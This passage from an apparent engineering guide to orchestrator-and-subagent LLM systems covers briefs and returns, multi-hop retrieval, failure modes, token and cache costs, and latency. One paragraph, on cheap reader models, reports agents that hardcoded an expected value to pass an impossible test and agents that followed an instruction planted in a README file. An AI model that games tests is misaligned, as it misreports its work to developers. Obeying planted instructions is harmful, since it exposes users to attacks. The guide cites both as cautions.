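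The last line matters because the program passes on only the subagent's final message. Piriyakulkij and colleagues put a similar line in their standard prompt, telling each subagent to finish with its result or the exact path of the file containing it.

### What the subagents should send back

A free-form summary suits an open question, such as why a company's sales fell, because the orchestrator can't predict what the subagent will find. But the orchestrator can't see what the subagent chose to leave out. For example, it can't tell from "Revenue was about €4.8 billion" that the report also contained a restated figure.

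Fixed fields make omissions visible. A program can count the records, find empty fields and detect when one figure is in thousands while the others are in millions. But no one can define a field for something they didn't expect, so the good brief adds a free-text note to its fixed fields.

A quotation with a page number lets the orchestrator check a figure without opening the report. A program can also confirm, with very little compute, that the quotation appears in the report word for word and contains the figure. This catches invented quotations, but not a real number taken from the wrong column. A table row may read "Revenue 4,812 4,377", with the years in a heading further up, so the subagent has to quote the heading too.

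A subagent can save its work in a file and send the orchestrator only a reference, so it doesn't have to condense the work into a message. Anthropic recommends this for code, reports and data. The content then doesn't change as it passes between agents, and the orchestrator doesn't fill its context with text it may never need. But the orchestrator has to open the file when something looks wrong. If it relies on the covering message instead, it won't see the evidence saved in the file.

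These forms work well together. In AOrchestra, a return typically contains a short summary, references to files, and any error messages or logs. The error messages let the orchestrator distinguish a subagent that searched and found nothing from one whose search tool failed. A record with its quotation might take 150 tokens, so the records for all 40 reports would take 6,000. The orchestrator can read every record and check the original reports in doubtful cases.

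### When the second fact depends on the first

Suppose the user asks for the 2025 revenue of the company that bought Norda's chip business. Norda's own report, number 12, names Velt as the buyer. Velt's revenue is in report 31, which doesn't mention the purchase. If eight subagents each receive this question once, the one with report 12 will return the name Velt, but the one with report 31 will return nothing, because it can't tell that Velt is relevant. Neither has misread its report, but the orchestrator still lacks the answer. It can get the answer by sending out a second question, "What was Velt's revenue in 2025?"

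Questions like this are called multi-hop. PARSER, the system by Li and colleagues with fixed portions and a trained lead agent, is designed for them. It works in rounds:

1. The lead agent, which sees the question but never the document, writes one or more narrower queries.
2. The program sends each query to every reader. A reader is a model call with one portion of up to 4,096 tokens.
3. Readers that find something relevant return it. The others abstain, and the program drops their replies.
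4. The lead agent uses the findings to write its next queries, or answers. It can take up to 12 rounds.

An 896,000-token document needs about 220 readers, but the number of rounds depends on the question and hardly changes with the document's length. Every portion remains available, so a passage that looked irrelevant in round one can supply the answer in round two.

The researchers compared PARSER with models that read the whole text and with MemAgent, which reads one portion after another and keeps a running summary. The questions came from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, with irrelevant paragraphs added to lengthen the text. Scores are the percentage of correct answers on 128 questions:

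| Method | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 tokens | 896,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B reads everything, with reasoning | 80.5 | 74.2 | 31.3 |
| MemAgent, Qwen3.5-4B | 81.3 | 77.9 | 72.9 |
| PARSER, Qwen3.5-4B | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads everything, maximum reasoning | 82.0 | 80.5 | 78.9 |

PARSER's training questions also came from HotpotQA. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which PARSER hadn't been trained on, DeepSeek did better at every length up to 224,000 tokens, and PARSER led only at 448,000 and 896,000. A strong model that can read the whole text reliably doesn't need to divide it among subagents.

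Another experiment separates the effects of the repeated questions and the small portions. At 896,000 tokens, the small Qwen model scored 34.4 when it read everything and answered without reasoning. When the lead agent asked the questions but a single reader had the whole text, the score was 53.1. Dividing the text among many readers raised it to 85.4. At 7,000 tokens, the corresponding scores were 75.8, 83.9 and 85.7. Most of the gain on short texts came from the lead agent, while division contributed more on long ones. The lead agent's training also contributed, since the model that read everything had no such training.

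PARSER's comparison with MemAgent shows a risk for a single agent that keeps notes and clears old documents. The test used pairs of documents with the same evidence, with the first fact before the second in one version and after it in the other. MemAgent did much worse when the order was reversed, because it passed the second fact before it knew that the fact mattered, and either didn't note it or dropped it from the summary. PARSER's accuracy stayed stable. A note-taking agent that reads Norda's report at number 12 will recognise Velt at number 31, but if the reports were in the opposite order, it would have to go back to the Velt report, which it can do only if it still has access to the files.

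The drawback is that a model has to reread every portion in every round, though caching reduces the repeated processing and most readers write only a few words. The reader models also need to be capable enough. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion one lowered the score at 896,000 tokens from 85.4 to 69.3, while using a 9-billion one made almost no difference.

### How the combination fails

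In 2025, Cemri and colleagues listed 14 failure modes in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), based on runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the MAST collection has 1,642 runs, which a language model labelled. The failures are grouped by whether they come from how the developer specified the system, how the agents worked together, or how they checked the result. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares as 42%, 37% and 21%, but it describes a set of just over 200 runs, so the shares in the larger set may differ.

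Several of the modes are familiar problems with briefs and returns. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists cases where agents continue despite an ambiguous instruction, withhold relevant information, stop before the task is complete, or approve a wrong result. Other modes don't apply to subagents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that three of them (losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating a step) assume that the agents share one process. Two subagents with separate contexts can still duplicate each other's searches, as Anthropic's did. MAST is a useful checklist for reading logs, but it doesn't show how many of these failures a single agent would have avoided.

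#### Evidence that nobody puts together

Sometimes every agent reads its part correctly and the group still misses the answer. HiddenBench tests this with 65 decisions in which each agent knows something the others don't. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. They all know facts that favor two places, one across a bridge and the other through a tunnel. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. The other two agents hold facts that together rule out the tunnel, so the group should choose the third option, a hill.

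Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran the test with 15 models. Groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Part of the gap comes from task selection, because the researchers kept only those generated tasks that GPT-4.1 could usually solve with all the information and seldom with part of it. The 30.1% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often real groups succeed. Human groups showed the same weakness on three of the tasks, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people with all the facts.

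The most useful results come from changing how the agents exchange information. These are the percentages of correct decisions on 18 of the tasks:

| Exchange | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Free discussion, with one agent summarising every round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Two rounds of sharing facts and objections, then a decision | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent lists all its facts at the start | 92.6 | 98.2 |

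The models could combine the facts once they had them, but in free discussion they tended to agree on what everyone already knew before anyone mentioned the rest. Merely asking them to share everything was much less effective, raising GPT-4.1's score on three tasks from about 20% to 47%.

An orchestrator with subagents has an advantage over these groups because it can require every subagent to list its facts. It loses that advantage if it asks for conclusions instead. Suppose that, according to report 7, its company bought a rival in 2025, and report 22 gives the rival's own revenue for the year. A table that lists both companies may count some revenue twice. Each figure is right, so the orchestrator can find the problem only by comparing the note about the purchase from report 7 with the record from report 22.

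The evidence that larger groups do worse is weaker. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But each group size from five to seven had only five tasks, which differed from those for the other sizes, and groups of six gained more than groups of five. *Consilience* (2026) concludes only that adding agents or rounds doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

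#### Stopping early and adding up wrongly

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data among 2 to 100 agents and let them organise themselves. The 30 tasks range from finding the largest number, where each agent can contribute one partial result, to sorting all the data, where every agent may need information from every other. The amount of data grows with the number of agents. The table shows success rates for the open model GPT-OSS-120B as a group of agents and as a single agent with all the data.

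| Agents in the group | Simple totals: single agent | Simple totals: group | Sorting and similar: single agent | Sorting and similar: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 |

The groups did worse than the single agent in every row, even though the single agent got much worse as the data grew. The groups faced stricter rules than an orchestrator's subagents do, because no agent was in charge and the score is the share of agents that give the complete answer. Xu's divided value look-ups, where one orchestrator combined the results, went much better than these totals.

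Liu and colleagues looked for the causes in about 300 runs, half of which had succeeded. In 37% of the runs, at least one agent submitted its answer too early. One such agent had heard from only 28 of 100 agents and answered 208 when the correct answer was 114. In 30% of the runs, the agents still disagreed at the end, and one run ended with 12 different answers. In 29%, an agent had all the data but calculated wrongly, for example answering 619 instead of 620. Some runs had more than one of these faults.

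An orchestrator can prevent much of this with ordinary code. A program can check that it has 40 records before continuing, and it can do the addition. Making one agent responsible for the answer avoids a final disagreement, but that agent can become a bottleneck. In the sorting tasks, groups did worse when one agent emerged as leader, because it had to take in too much data.

Silo-Bench also gives a reason not to expect too much from shared files. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 31.5% of cases when its agents communicated through files and in 40.4% when they sent every message to everyone. For the other two models, files worked better than messages to everyone but worse than messages to chosen agents. Files keep information intact, but an agent still has to know which file to open and what to do with its contents.

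#### Signs in the logs

A developer can find most of these failures by comparing the briefs, the returns and the final answer:

| Sign | Probable failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two subagents ran the same searches or opened the same pages | Duplicated work | State in each brief what the others are covering |
| An expected item has no record | Gap | Write a new brief for that item only |
| Two records give different values for the same thing | Contradiction | Compare definitions and quotations, then reopen the source |
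| The final answer neither uses nor rejects a fact from a return | Evidence not combined | List all returned facts and notes before drafting |

The orchestrator can notice a gap only if it has a list of what to expect. The 40 reports provide one, but a request for every board member in an industry doesn't, so the orchestrator has to list the companies before dividing them among subagents.

A majority vote is not a reliable way to resolve contradictions between subagents. Two may have found the same early press release while a third found the audited accounts, and the majority would then be wrong. Often both figures are correct, because one includes a business that the other leaves out. If the records contain the quotation, the period and the unit, the orchestrator can usually tell whether one figure is wrong or the two cover different things. If they don't, it has to open the reports, and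 a few such cases would fill the context that the subagents were meant to keep short.

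## Calculate the cost in tokens, money and time

A single agent that keeps all 40 reports in its context resends the ones it has already read with every call, so each report is billed many times. Subagents avoid most of this repetition, but their prompts, briefs and returned results add tokens. Which design costs less depends mainly on the number of steps and the price of cached text.

### Input tokens

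Suppose an agent starts with a fixed prompt of b tokens (its standing instructions and tool descriptions), and each of n steps adds d tokens. The call at step i then sends b + di tokens, and all n calls together send:

input of one agent = nb + dn(n + 1)/2

If m subagents share the steps equally, each runs n/m of them. Putting n/m in place of n and multiplying by m gives:

input of m subagents = nb + dn(n/m + 1)/2

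The term nb is the same in both formulas because the number of calls is the same. They leave out the call in which each agent opens its first document, which adds b tokens per agent.

For the 40 reports, d is 10,000. Leaving b aside, one agent sends 10,000 × 40 × 41/2 = 8.2 million tokens. Eight subagents send 10,000 × 40 × 6/2 = 1.2 million in total, so the single agent sends 6.8 times as many. Eisele (2026) does the same calculation in *More Context, More Cost?* for a conversation that grows by 10,000 tokens with each of 20 requests. The last request contains 200,000 tokens, but the 20 requests total 2.1 million, which costs $4.20 at $2 per million.

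Real agents' bills grow more slowly than this. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) found that the token bills of single agents in production rose with the number of rounds to the power 1.39. Doubling the rounds therefore multiplied the bill by about 2.6, whereas the formula predicts nearly 4 for a long run. The gap could exist because agents clear or compact their contexts, or because they read less per step as they go on.

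### Cached text

Prompt caching makes the rereading cheaper. Let w be the price of writing a token to the cache and r the price of reading it back, both as multiples of the ordinary input price. An agent writes each report once and reads it back on every later call, so the costs are:

cost of one agent = wdn + rdn(n − 1)/2

cost of m subagents = wdn + rdn(n/m − 1)/2

The results are in price-equivalent tokens, the number of ordinary input tokens that would cost the same. For years, typical values were w = 1.25 for writes and r = 0.1 for reads. Both designs write 400,000 tokens, equivalent to 500,000. The single agent also reads back 7.8 million tokens, equivalent to 780,000, for a total of 1.28 million. The subagents read back 800,000, equivalent to 80,000, for a total of 0.58 million. The subagents' advantage shrinks from 6.8-fold in tokens processed to 2.2-fold in price.

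Here, caching cuts the single agent's cost by 84% and the subagents' cost by 52%. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% in 500 agent sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Prices in December 2026

Cached text has since become even cheaper on some models. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists r = 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.05 for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, while most older Claude models remain at 0.1. The table shows what the text of the 40 reports alone would cost at these prices and those in OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

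| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cache read, per million | One agent | Eight subagents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $18.72 | $5.80 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $5.56 | $4.16 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $3.56 | $2.16 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $1.78 | $1.08 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.572 | $0.058 | 9.9 |

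The high ratios for Astra and Haiku come from surcharges on long prompts. OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices of GPT-6 Astra for any request over 272,000 tokens, and 13 of the single agent's 40 calls are longer than that. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that length. The higher rate applies to 30 of the single agent's 40 calls and to none of the subagents' calls. The other Claude models in the table have no surcharge.

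Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens and also charges $4.50 per million tokens per hour to keep text in the cache. Storing all 40 reports for an hour would cost $1.80. Price comparisons between companies are rough, because the same report can have a different token count on each company's models.

### A full budget for the 40 reports

Report text isn't the whole bill. The budget below adds the other items at Opus 5.5 prices, where a million output tokens cost $20. It assumes:

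- a fixed prompt of 10,000 tokens for every agent
- 500 tokens of output per report, for reasoning, the record and the next tool call
- an orchestrator that opens three reports, writes eight briefs of 300 tokens and receives eight returns of 1,000 tokens
- a final table of 3,000 tokens, whichever agent writes it

It also includes a single agent that clears the report text after every five reports but keeps its own output.

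| Item | One agent, keeps everything | One agent, clears old reports | Eight subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | $0.13 | $0.13 | $0.48 |
| Report text | $3.56 | $2.16 | $2.16 |
| Agents' earlier output, sent again | $0.17 | $0.49 | $0.08 |
| New output | $0.46 | $0.46 | $0.56 |
| Orchestrator and briefs | – | – | $0.40 |
| Total | $4.32 | $3.24 | $3.68 |

Subagents cost 15% less than the agent that keeps everything and 14% more than the agent that clears. The 15% saving is much smaller than the token formulas suggest. The agent that clears rereads as little report text as the subagents do, because it also never holds more than five reports, and it has only one fixed prompt and no orchestrator. Most of the $0.49 is spent writing that agent's earlier output to the cache again after each clearing.

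### Why groups of agents usually use more tokens

The budget assumes that eight subagents read exactly what one agent would have read, but in practice they usually read more. Anthropic's research system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and the orchestrated groups in Kim's experiments used about three times as many.

One reason is that subagents search more. Each decides when it has seen enough, and its fresh window lacks the record of failed searches that might have made a single agent give up. The extra searching may improve the answer, but it quickly uses up any saving. If each of the eight subagents opens one more document than it needs, the budget rises by $0.60, to within four cents of the budget for the agent that keeps everything. Anthropic and OpenAI also charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, so 20 extra searches by each subagent would add $1.60 in fees alone.

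Subagents also reread the same context. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), which describes agents that start subagents from code, identifies rereading shared documents as the main recurring cost. Caching reduces this cost only if the shared text comes before anything that differs between the subagents' prompts, such as the role or brief.

Shortening the fixed prompt saves money for a single agent, and more for a group. *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs* (Katz, O'Keefe and Yee, 2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor removed about two thirds of its standing instructions. Cursor also cut the tool descriptions in its fixed prompt by 60% by loading rarely used tools only on demand. Together with better caching and other changes, these cuts lowered users' token costs by 7% with no loss of quality. In the budget for the 40 reports, halving the fixed prompt would save a single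 agent $0.07. It would save the subagents $0.24 in total, plus a few cents for the orchestrator.

The third reason is duplicated work, which can come from vague briefs or from cutting too much text. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

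### Measured bills

*Your prompt is 3% of the tokens* (Ward, 2026) breaks down the tokens used in one production run of an agent that plans software work from Jira, an issue tracker. The shares below count each output token as five input tokens, the ratio in Anthropic's prices.

| Kind of token | Tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written to the cache | 1,172,979 | 58% |
| Read from the cache | 8,697,896 | 34% |
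| Output | 29,957 | 6% |
| Uncached input | 39,003 | 2% |

The agent wrote more tokens to the cache than a million-token window can hold, so it must have dropped some text or written some of it twice. Pauses may have contributed, because the agent stopped to ask three questions and Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes. A pause is expensive when the context is long. If an Opus 5.5 agent loses the cache with 400,000 tokens in its context, the next call costs $2.00 in cache writes instead of $0.08 in reads.

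Ward then had a subagent fetch each Jira issue and return a short version, which the program also saved to disk. On a repeat of the task, the cost of cache writes fell by 44% and the total cost by 37%. These figures overstate the subagent's savings because they cover only the main agent, and because the second run found the short version already on disk and needed fewer rounds of review. The run does illustrate a saving that the formulas miss, since the main agent no longer has to reread the full issue on every later call.

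*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) examines longer sessions, tracing one engineer's use of Claude Code over ten weeks and 992.5 million tokens. Cache reads made up 94.8% of those tokens, cache writes 4.9% and output 0.4%. If all the models had cost the same per token, with r = 0.1, reads would have been about 54% of the bill and writes about 35%. Cached text per call averaged 70,000 tokens at the start of a session and 372,000 at the end, but it grew only 1.4-fold within a single task, so much of what the model reread was left over from earlier tasks. Opening a new session for each task would have removed that text without subagents.

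Dividing mostly saves cache reads, so it can't save much if they are a small part of the bill. One can check this quickly from the ratio of cache-read tokens to cache-write tokens in an agent's usage log. With w = 1.25 and r = 0.1, reads cost more than writes when this ratio is above 12.5. The ratio was 7.4 in Ward's run and 19.5 in the ten-week trace. The threshold is 25 on Opus 5.5 and 50 on Fable 5.2.

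Anyone who calculates the cost of subagents this way has to include the subagents' own logs. In the ten-week trace, the main session's log recorded only the last call of each subagent. The 106 subagents that ran while the main agent waited made 1,334 calls in total, and the main log understated their token use by a factor of ten. Based on that log alone, moving work into subagents would appear to save many tokens even if it saved none.

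Costs also vary a lot between runs of the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, COLM 2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agents, which worked alone and kept their full history, used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens.

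Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off as spending increased. The expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest cost at every stage, even though an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached one at Anthropic's listed prices (the paper reports roughly 80).

Bai and colleagues also asked the models to predict their own token use before starting. The predictions correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 or less) and were usually too low. A developer will get a better estimate from a few trial runs than from asking the agent. One run of each design isn't enough to detect a 15% difference, because identical runs often differ twofold.

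### Cheaper models for the reading

Agents in a group can use different models. If Haiku 5.5 does the reading for an Opus 5.5 orchestrator, the budget falls from $3.68 to about $0.47, including $0.38 for the orchestrator. OpenAI's price range is wider, with input prices for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna differing by a factor of 100.

Most of this saving comes from the cheaper model. A single Haiku agent that cleared old reports could do the whole job for about $0.09. Dividing the work lets a developer use the cheap model for reading and a strong one for the definitions, contradictions and final table.

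Using a cheaper model as the orchestrator is a poor way to save money. *The Harness Effect* (2026) measured how reliably six models delegated to subagents. The two strongest scored about 0.85, while the fast, cheap models scored only 0.42 to 0.45. Ruan's results with a small orchestrator support the same conclusion.

Cheap readers have weaknesses too. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) describes a programming task whose test no honest solution could pass. In 10 of 13 configurations, all from one family of models, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected value into the code. In another experiment, agents followed an instruction planted in a project's README file 16 times out of 20. Web pages can also contain planted instructions, so a cheap reader shouldn't have tools that could do damage.

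Mane suggests using cheap models only for steps whose acceptance check a developer can write beforehand. A developer can write one for extracting a revenue figure with its quotation, but not for deciding whether a restated figure is comparable with last year's. The check also has to be cheap. If the Opus orchestrator reopens all 40 reports to verify the records, caching the reports costs at least $2.00, more than four times the rest of the bill. Checking the quotations with a program costs almost nothing.

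Anthropic also takes 50% off the price of input and output tokens for requests it can process later in a batch. This works best for readers that need only one call, since an agent with tools would have to wait for a new batch at every step.

### Time

Subagents that run at the same time finish when the slowest one does, so:

time = planning + slowest subagent + combination

*AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) found that a model in a paper-screening system took an average of 25 seconds to score one research paper. This example assumes that each of the 40 reports also takes 25 seconds, planning takes 90 seconds and writing the final table takes 60 seconds.

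| Set-up | Planning | Reading | Combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | – | 1,000 s | 60 s | 1,060 s |
| Eight subagents, equally fast | 90 s | 125 s | 60 s | 275 s |
| Eight subagents, slowest takes twice as long | 90 s | 250 s | 60 s | 400 s |
| Eight subagents, slowest takes four times as long | 90 s | 500 s | 60 s | 650 s |

The speed-up ranges from 3.9-fold down to 1.6-fold, depending entirely on how long the slowest subagent takes. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) proves that the speed-up of the parallel stage can't exceed the subagents' total working time divided by that of the slowest. Using 40 subagents would cut the total time to 175 seconds at best, including 150 seconds for planning and combination.

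Estimates that use average times are therefore too optimistic. The paper-screening study calculates that five parallel workers handle five papers 2.9 times as fast as one worker, but this assumes that each takes the average time. One call in twenty took 49 seconds or more, almost twice the average.

*Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) measured a tutoring system with three parallel agents. Each agent had a median time of 2.9 to 3.0 seconds, but the median wait for all three to finish was 4.0 seconds. The agent with the longest input was the slowest in about half of all requests, which is a reason to give subagents equal amounts of text. Times vary more when agents run for many steps. *Heddle* (2026) profiled coding runs in which the slowest took more than four times as long as the median, although these runs came from a training system, where large batches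 make extreme cases more likely.

An orchestrator can't simply estimate these times itself, because models tend to give the time a human engineer would need, according to *SquidAgent* (2026). SquidAgent's orchestrator estimates the length of the output instead. It runs subtasks in parallel only if the longest one, plus the time spent rediscovering what the orchestrator already knows, would take less time than running them all in sequence.

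### The delay when a new window opens

Before a model can write its first word, the server has to process every part of the prompt that isn't cached. A subagent's prompt normally begins differently from the orchestrator's, so the server has to process the subagent's standing instructions and brief from scratch, and the user waits longer for the first word. Clearing and compaction cause the same delay.

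*SmoothAgent* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this delay by processing text early. When the main agent decides to delegate, the server immediately starts processing the subagent's standing instructions, then processes the brief piece by piece while the main agent is still writing it. For compaction, the server prepares the summary shortly before the context reaches its limit.

They tested the method on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. It cut the wait for the first word after a context change by about 62% on average, across subagents and three ways of shortening a context. The largest reduction, 11.9-fold, was for summarising, where the ordinary method has to write the summary and then process the new context while the user waits. These figures measure only the delay after a context change, not the time a whole task takes. The method requires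 control of the server, so a developer who uses a model through an API has to wait for the provider to adopt it.

The orchestrator can lose its cache as well if its subagents take longer than five minutes, which would add $0.19 to the budget above. Anthropic offers a one-hour cache, but writing to it costs twice the ordinary input price.

### The break-even point

On price alone, subagents beat an agent that keeps everything if the rereading they avoid costs more than everything they add:

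r × dn²(1 − 1/m)/2 > H

The left side is the difference between the two caching formulas. H is the net cost, in price-equivalent tokens, of the additional fixed prompts, briefs, returns, orchestrator calls and duplicated reading. In the Opus 5.5 budget, the left side is 350,000 and H is about 190,000, so subagents are cheaper. With eight subagents and the same overhead, the break-even point is around 30 reports. It falls to about 20 on a model with r = 0.1 and rises to 42 on Fable 5.2, where dividing the 40 reports would add about $0.18. The break-even point is higher for shorter documents. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens according to Anthropic, and at that length an Opus 5.5 agent would have to open more than 50 pages before subagents became cheaper.

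Rong He puts the break-even much higher, at 403 findings for equal spending, because his calculation includes hand-off losses. He estimates that each additional layer of agents keeps only 54% of what a single agent would keep. Most of the estimated loss is based on how often an agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, which was 57% of the time when the search returned only one result. But an agent may not mention a result because it is irrelevant, and the result stays in its context anyway. A subagent that must return one record per report should lose far less, so 403 is probably much too high for a task like this one.

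There is no such break-even point against an agent that clears old reports. It pays the same for report text at any number of reports, provided it clears them as often as the subagents open new windows, and it has less overhead. Subagents on the same model then have to justify their cost in accuracy or speed:

value of additional correct facts + value of time saved > additional cost

For the 40 reports, eight subagents cost $0.44 more than the agent that clears, and they finish 11 minutes sooner if the slowest takes twice as long as the others. In the earlier example, the clearing agent got 38 facts right, while eight subagents got about 37 after hand-off losses. Saving 11 minutes may be worth the extra money and the lost fact when someone is waiting at a screen, but it may not be for a job that runs overnight.

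## Check whether dividing the context produced the gain

Suppose eight subagents get 37 of 40 facts right and a single agent gets 30. The shorter contexts may be the reason, but the subagents may also have opened more pages, reasoned for longer or checked more figures. A single agent might have done just as well if allowed to do as much work. We can't tell from Anthropic's 90.2% gain or Kim and colleagues' comparison whether dividing the context made the difference, because their groups of agents typically did much more work than the single agents.

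To fix this, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) recommends comparing a group of agents with the best single agent on the same total budget, which includes the text the agents read and write and the messages they send each other. Researchers disagree about what to hold equal, though, and studies that hold different quantities equal reach different conclusions.

### The data processing argument

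Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue from information theory that one agent should normally do at least as well as a group. Call the correct answer Y, everything in the single agent's context C, and the messages that the members of a group pass on M. The argument has four steps:

1. The group's members write M from C, so M can't contain anything about Y that isn't already in C.
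2. Mutual information, written I(Y;C), measures how much knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, rewriting C can't increase it, so I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).
3. A reader who has C could write the same messages and then treat them exactly as the group's last agent does. That reader would be right as often as the group.
4. The lowest error rate anyone can reach from C is therefore no higher than the lowest from M.

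Suppose a company's revenue could be any of four figures, all equally likely beforehand. The report shows which one is correct, so it carries two bits of information about the answer. A subagent's return that rules out only two of the figures carries one bit, and even an ideal orchestrator that reads only the return will be right only half the time.

The theorem is sound, but it applies to an ideal reader, and real models use a long context imperfectly. Tran and Kiela allow for this by supposing that the model works from a damaged copy of C. The inequality doesn't determine whether that copy holds more information about Y than M does. The whole case for subagents is that each one writes its part of M from a short context, which it may read well, so M can keep facts that the single agent overlooks.

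The argument also depends on M coming from C. If a single agent stops after 25 reports, C contains only those 25, and subagents that read all 40 will return facts that were never in C. This happens all the time with search agents, because each new query can bring up a page that the other design never opened. The inequality therefore applies only if the single agent has opened all the same pages, so the practical question is whether it would have done so with the same budget.

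Finally, Tran and Kiela present the result as applying to a fixed budget of reasoning tokens, but the inequality doesn't limit computation. The reader in step 3 can copy the group only by also doing the group's work. Only an experiment can show whether one agent does better with the same number of tokens.

### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of multi-hop questions, FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They capped the number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. A single agent could use the whole cap in one call, while the members of a group had to share it.

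They tried five kinds of group. In the sequential group, a planner broke the question into steps and each agent passed its result to the next. In the parallel group, agents worked on separate subtasks and another agent combined the results. This is the closest of the five to an orchestrator with subagents. The others were a group with assigned roles such as solver and skeptic, a debate, and an ensemble in which a judge picked one of several independent answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

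| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent leads from 500 tokens upwards, though three of the groups have almost caught up by 10,000. A cap of 100 tokens is too low for any design to reason properly, and the groups didn't always keep to it. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported thinking tokens averaged 281 as a sequential group and 84 as a single agent.

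At the higher caps, the groups also used more of their allowed tokens than the single agent did. With a cap of 10,000 thinking tokens on MuSiQue, Qwen averaged 1,462 as a single agent, 4,465 in the debate and 6,230 in the ensemble, yet the single agent scored highest. Token use is harder to compare for Gemini 2.5 Flash. As a single agent with the same cap, its reported count was 1,687 thinking tokens per question, but its visible reasoning came to only about 359.

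The errors show that a group can lose correct answers when its agents pass messages. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly only as a single agent, and 72 only as a sequential group. In 23 of those 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final answer. However, the group considered about twice as many people, places and other entities per question as the single agent did, which probably helped it with the 72.

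### Damage to the context

To test the exception for imperfect readers, Tran and Kiela damaged the context. They used Qwen on MuSiQue with a cap of 1,000 tokens and compared the single agent with the sequential group. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the undamaged runs and for the heaviest damage of each kind.

| Damage | One agent | Sequential group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
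| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6 | 23.3 |
| 70% of the words deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 70% of the words masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% of the tokens replaced at random | 20.0 | 22.5 |

The group does better than the single agent only when most of the text is masked or replaced. With random replacement the 95% intervals don't overlap, so the reversal is probably real. But the damaged text was the model's own reasoning, which the program altered just before the model wrote its answer. The program left the messages between the group's steps intact, so the group still had undamaged notes to use. This is a different problem from a model overlooking a figure on page 90 of a report. The added sentences are more like real distractors, but they barely affected the single agent, so we can't tell from them whether a group handles distractors better.

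The main experiment has the same limit. The published prompts contain the question but no documents, and the agents had no search tool, so the models answered from memory. Every member of a group had the same memory, and no context came close to 400,000 tokens. The results are good evidence against dividing a chain of reasoning among copies of one model when the whole problem fits easily in one context, but they provide little evidence about dividing 40 reports, where the reading is the difficult part.

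### Which comparisons can show a gain

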